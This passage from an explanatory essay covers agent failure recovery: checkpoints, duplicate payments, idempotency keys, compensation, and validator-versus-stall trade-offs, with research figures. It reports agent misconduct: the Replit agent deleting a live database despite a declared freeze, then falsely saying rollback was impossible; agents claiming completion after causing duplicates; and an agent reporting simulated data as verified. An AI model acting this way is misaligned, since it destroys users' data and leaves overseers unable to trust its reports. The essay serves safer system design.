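In 60 of the 68 runs with evidence (88%), no agent acted on it. In one of those 60, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

No person checked Claude's readings, which is a serious limit. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, which allows a partial check: Claude's starting point was within one step of theirs in 59% of these. The sample also contains only failures. Runs in which an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself probably succeeded and so aren't in the sample, which means the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

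The repairs typically failed because the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the last one, so the agents went back into the same loop in a different form. Claude judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 a restart would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran these tasks, though. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so some of the 56 might have gone better the second time, and some of the 35 might still have failed. Saving an agent's state also doesn't detect errors, so something else has to notice the error and choose how far back to go.

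### A crash that became an answer

In 26 of 58 runs of a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the coordinating agent and the run crashed, which was a visible stop. In 25 of those 26 runs, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written, and the benchmark scored it like any other. This finding came from a text search of the raw records, so it doesn't depend on Claude's reading.

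The people who labelled these 25 runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of them, most often the one that browsed the web. A script that ended with an error message would have prevented this mistake. Ordinary code had turned a stop into a silent failure, as it did when Wu's assistant sent out leftover headings as a weekly review.

### Why a restored agent may pay twice

In a process pair, the payment service's request keeps its number when it is resent, so the new primary recognises the repeat. An agent has no stored request to resend, so the model writes a new one, which may differ from the original.

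*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent transferred money and attached a reference that the bank used to recognise repeats. The agent then crashed, and the harness restored it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent wrote the request again with a new reference, so the bank treated it as a new payment. The payment went through twice in all 10 restored runs and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The test used one model and one harness, but the cause is general, since a restored agent has no memory of the payment. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, none of which guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

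A lost reply can have the same effect without any crash. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built simulated services for billing, email and other tasks, and kept a ledger of every action that took effect. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received instructions to do everything exactly once while faults interrupted their requests. For the six strongest models, the share of runs with a duplicate was:

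| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out, but replied with an error | 8% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The strong models handle a lost reply well because they check whether the action went through before they retry. After a timeout, they read the list of charges, find theirs and move on. Retrying without this check often repeats the action. In *UndoBench* (Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents' recovery, it did so in 53% of trials after a lost reply.

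Checking whether a transfer went through doesn't help while the request is still on its way. Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on the delay. Suppose the request for Monday's transfer times out. If the network has lost it, the agent must send it again or the owner gets nothing. But the request may only be delayed for longer than the agent is willing to wait. Until the agent resends, it sees exactly the same things in both cases, so it resends in both, and in the second case the owner gets the money twice.

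Waiting works if the delay has a short, known limit. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour was enough in only 84%, and the average run took 50 minutes of simulated time.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the service stores with a request so that it acts on each label only once. When Li let every service accept such keys, the agents attached one in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates across all the faults fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

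It is therefore safer for ordinary code to make the key. For the payment service, the harness could build it from the shop's number and the date, so that Monday's transfer gets the same key however the model words the request. The key has to identify the task, not just the amount and the recipient, because two payments of $500 to the same person may both be intended. The harness also has to store its record of used keys where restoring the agent can't erase it.

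An operator can't count on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the runs that produced one, the agent said it had completed the task.

### Undoing what has already happened

When a wrong action has taken effect, the remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. The accounting program can't delete a transfer from the bank's history, but it can request the money back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever permits an agent to take an action with outside effects should specify the compensation at the same time. The paper acknowledges gaps in its design, since nobody can unsend an email, and reversing one agent's work may disrupt another's if several are acting at once.

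Compensation is also only a partial repair. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate, because the customer was still charged twice. The refund can fail too, or arrive after the owner has spent the money.

Few agent systems offer even this much. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found that 27 of the 435 works it classified had any rollback mechanism. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an operating layer for agents that records evidence about outside effects but doesn't compensate for them.

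Holding the action back is often better. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a 2026 system that collects an agent's outgoing actions in an outbox and releases them only after checking them together. The payment service could work this way, since nothing else it does depends on the transfer having gone out. This is harder for an agent booking a trip, because it may need the confirmed flight before it can choose a hotel.

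### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters.

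The freeze was only text given to the model. The agent still had access to the live database, which it also used for development, so nothing stopped it from running the destructive command. SaaStr attributes the deletion to the agent's reaction to some empty query results, but that explanation probably rests on the agent's own statements, which were unreliable.

The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, but it wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore databases. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and in posts that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, he wrote that "the rollback did work". A sound saved state had existed all along, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to return to it. If Lemkin had relied on the failed agent to tell him whether recovery was possible, he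 might have given up on the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it "unacceptable". Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation. The separation is the more important change because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

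A restore can still leave parts of a system inconsistent with each other. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database, which has its own restore function. An agent that had sent emails or payments after the checkpoint would therefore lose its memory of them, but their effects would remain, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

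### Trading silent failures for stalls

Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026), in *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, have a simple model of the trade between wrong results and unfinished tasks. A task goes through *N* stages, and the agent makes an error in each with probability *p*. After each stage, *K* validators check the work, and the task continues only if none of them objects. Each validator misses an error with probability *v*. With probability ρ the validators share a blind spot, in which case they all miss the error together or all catch it. The chance that an error gets past all of them is then

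*q* = ρ*v* + (1 − ρ)*v*ᴷ

When the validators catch an error, the agent tries to repair it, and the repair fails with probability *r*. The task then stalls and waits for a person. Adding up the stages gives upper limits for both outcomes:

silent failures ≤ *N* × *p* × *q*

stalls ≤ *N* × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *r*

Prifti and colleagues illustrate their model with five stages, three validators, *p* = 0.1, *v* = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1. These values give *q* = 0.06 + 0.0056, or about 6.6%. At most 3.3% of tasks then fail silently and at most 4.7% stall. Without enforced checks, at least 41% fail silently under the model's assumption that the agent never catches its own errors. That assumption is harsh, so enforced checks would probably reduce silent failures by less in practice.

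Nearly all of the 6.6% comes from the shared blind spot, so adding validators would barely help, as with a larger voting committee. No number of validators could bring the figure below 6%.

The benefit also depends on the agent. The figures in the table below are calculated through the five stages in order, so they are slightly lower than the limits above. The table also includes a weaker agent that makes an error in half of the stages and fails at half of its repairs. The last column uses the shop owner's costs, 100 for a wrong result and 2 for a missing one.

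| Agent | Correct | Silent failure | Stall | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1, no enforced checks | 59% | 41% | 0% | 4,100 |
| *p* = 0.1, with checks | 92% | 3% | 5% | 320 |
| *p* = 0.5, no enforced checks | 3% | 97% | 0% | 9,700 |
| *p* = 0.5, with checks | 21% | 5% | 74% | 670 |

The checks still protect the owner from the weaker agent, but they leave three quarters of its tasks to someone else. Prifti and colleagues also point out that a benchmark that doesn't include a person counts a stall as a failure, so it discourages stopping, as accuracy scores do.

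### Who receives the stalls

The owner's cost of 2 for a missing result leaves out the time of the person who has to deal with it. The model also leaves out false alarms, which stall tasks that were going well. Suppose each of the three validators wrongly rejects 2% of good work, independently of the others, and half of these rejections persist after a retry because the work has no error to fix. False alarms then cause 13 stalls per 100 tasks for the better agent, nearly three times as many as its real errors cause.

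At 1,000 tasks a day, that makes about 180 stalls instead of 46. If each takes ten minutes, the work grows from less than 8 hours a day to 30, which requires about four people instead of one. An agent's accuracy doesn't reliably predict this workload. Wang and colleagues cite a study of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's tasks and 29.6% of the other's.

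An overloaded reviewer can undo the benefit of stopping. If one person has to review all 180 stalls and approves half of them unread, about 23 of the 46 real errors still go out, and silent failures rise from 31 to 54 per 1,000 tasks. Even reviewers with enough time miss errors. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident but overlooked silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of ones aimed at the agent's particular work.

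The harness should therefore stop accepting new tasks when the queue is full. A stall that nobody answers should end in the allowed failure, which for the payment service means producing no total. Stalls with a common cause should also reach people as one question. If the card company's service breaks, a thousand shops' totals may stall within minutes, but one person can decide what to do about all of them.

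The person also needs to know what has already happened outside the agent. In Li's experiment, agents could ask a simulated operator who always knew which requests had taken effect. When the strongest models couldn't check for themselves, they asked in 87% of runs, and services without a way to check had fewer duplicates than services with one. A real clerk doesn't have the operator's knowledge, so the harness has to supply it from its own records, not from the agent's summary.

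For Monday's total, the handover note might record that the harness requested a transfer of $500 at 7:52 under the key "shop 17, Monday", that no reply came, and that the bank's list showed no such transfer at 7:53. If the bank honours keys, the clerk can safely resend the request under the same key. If it doesn't, the clerk should call the bank or wait until morning.
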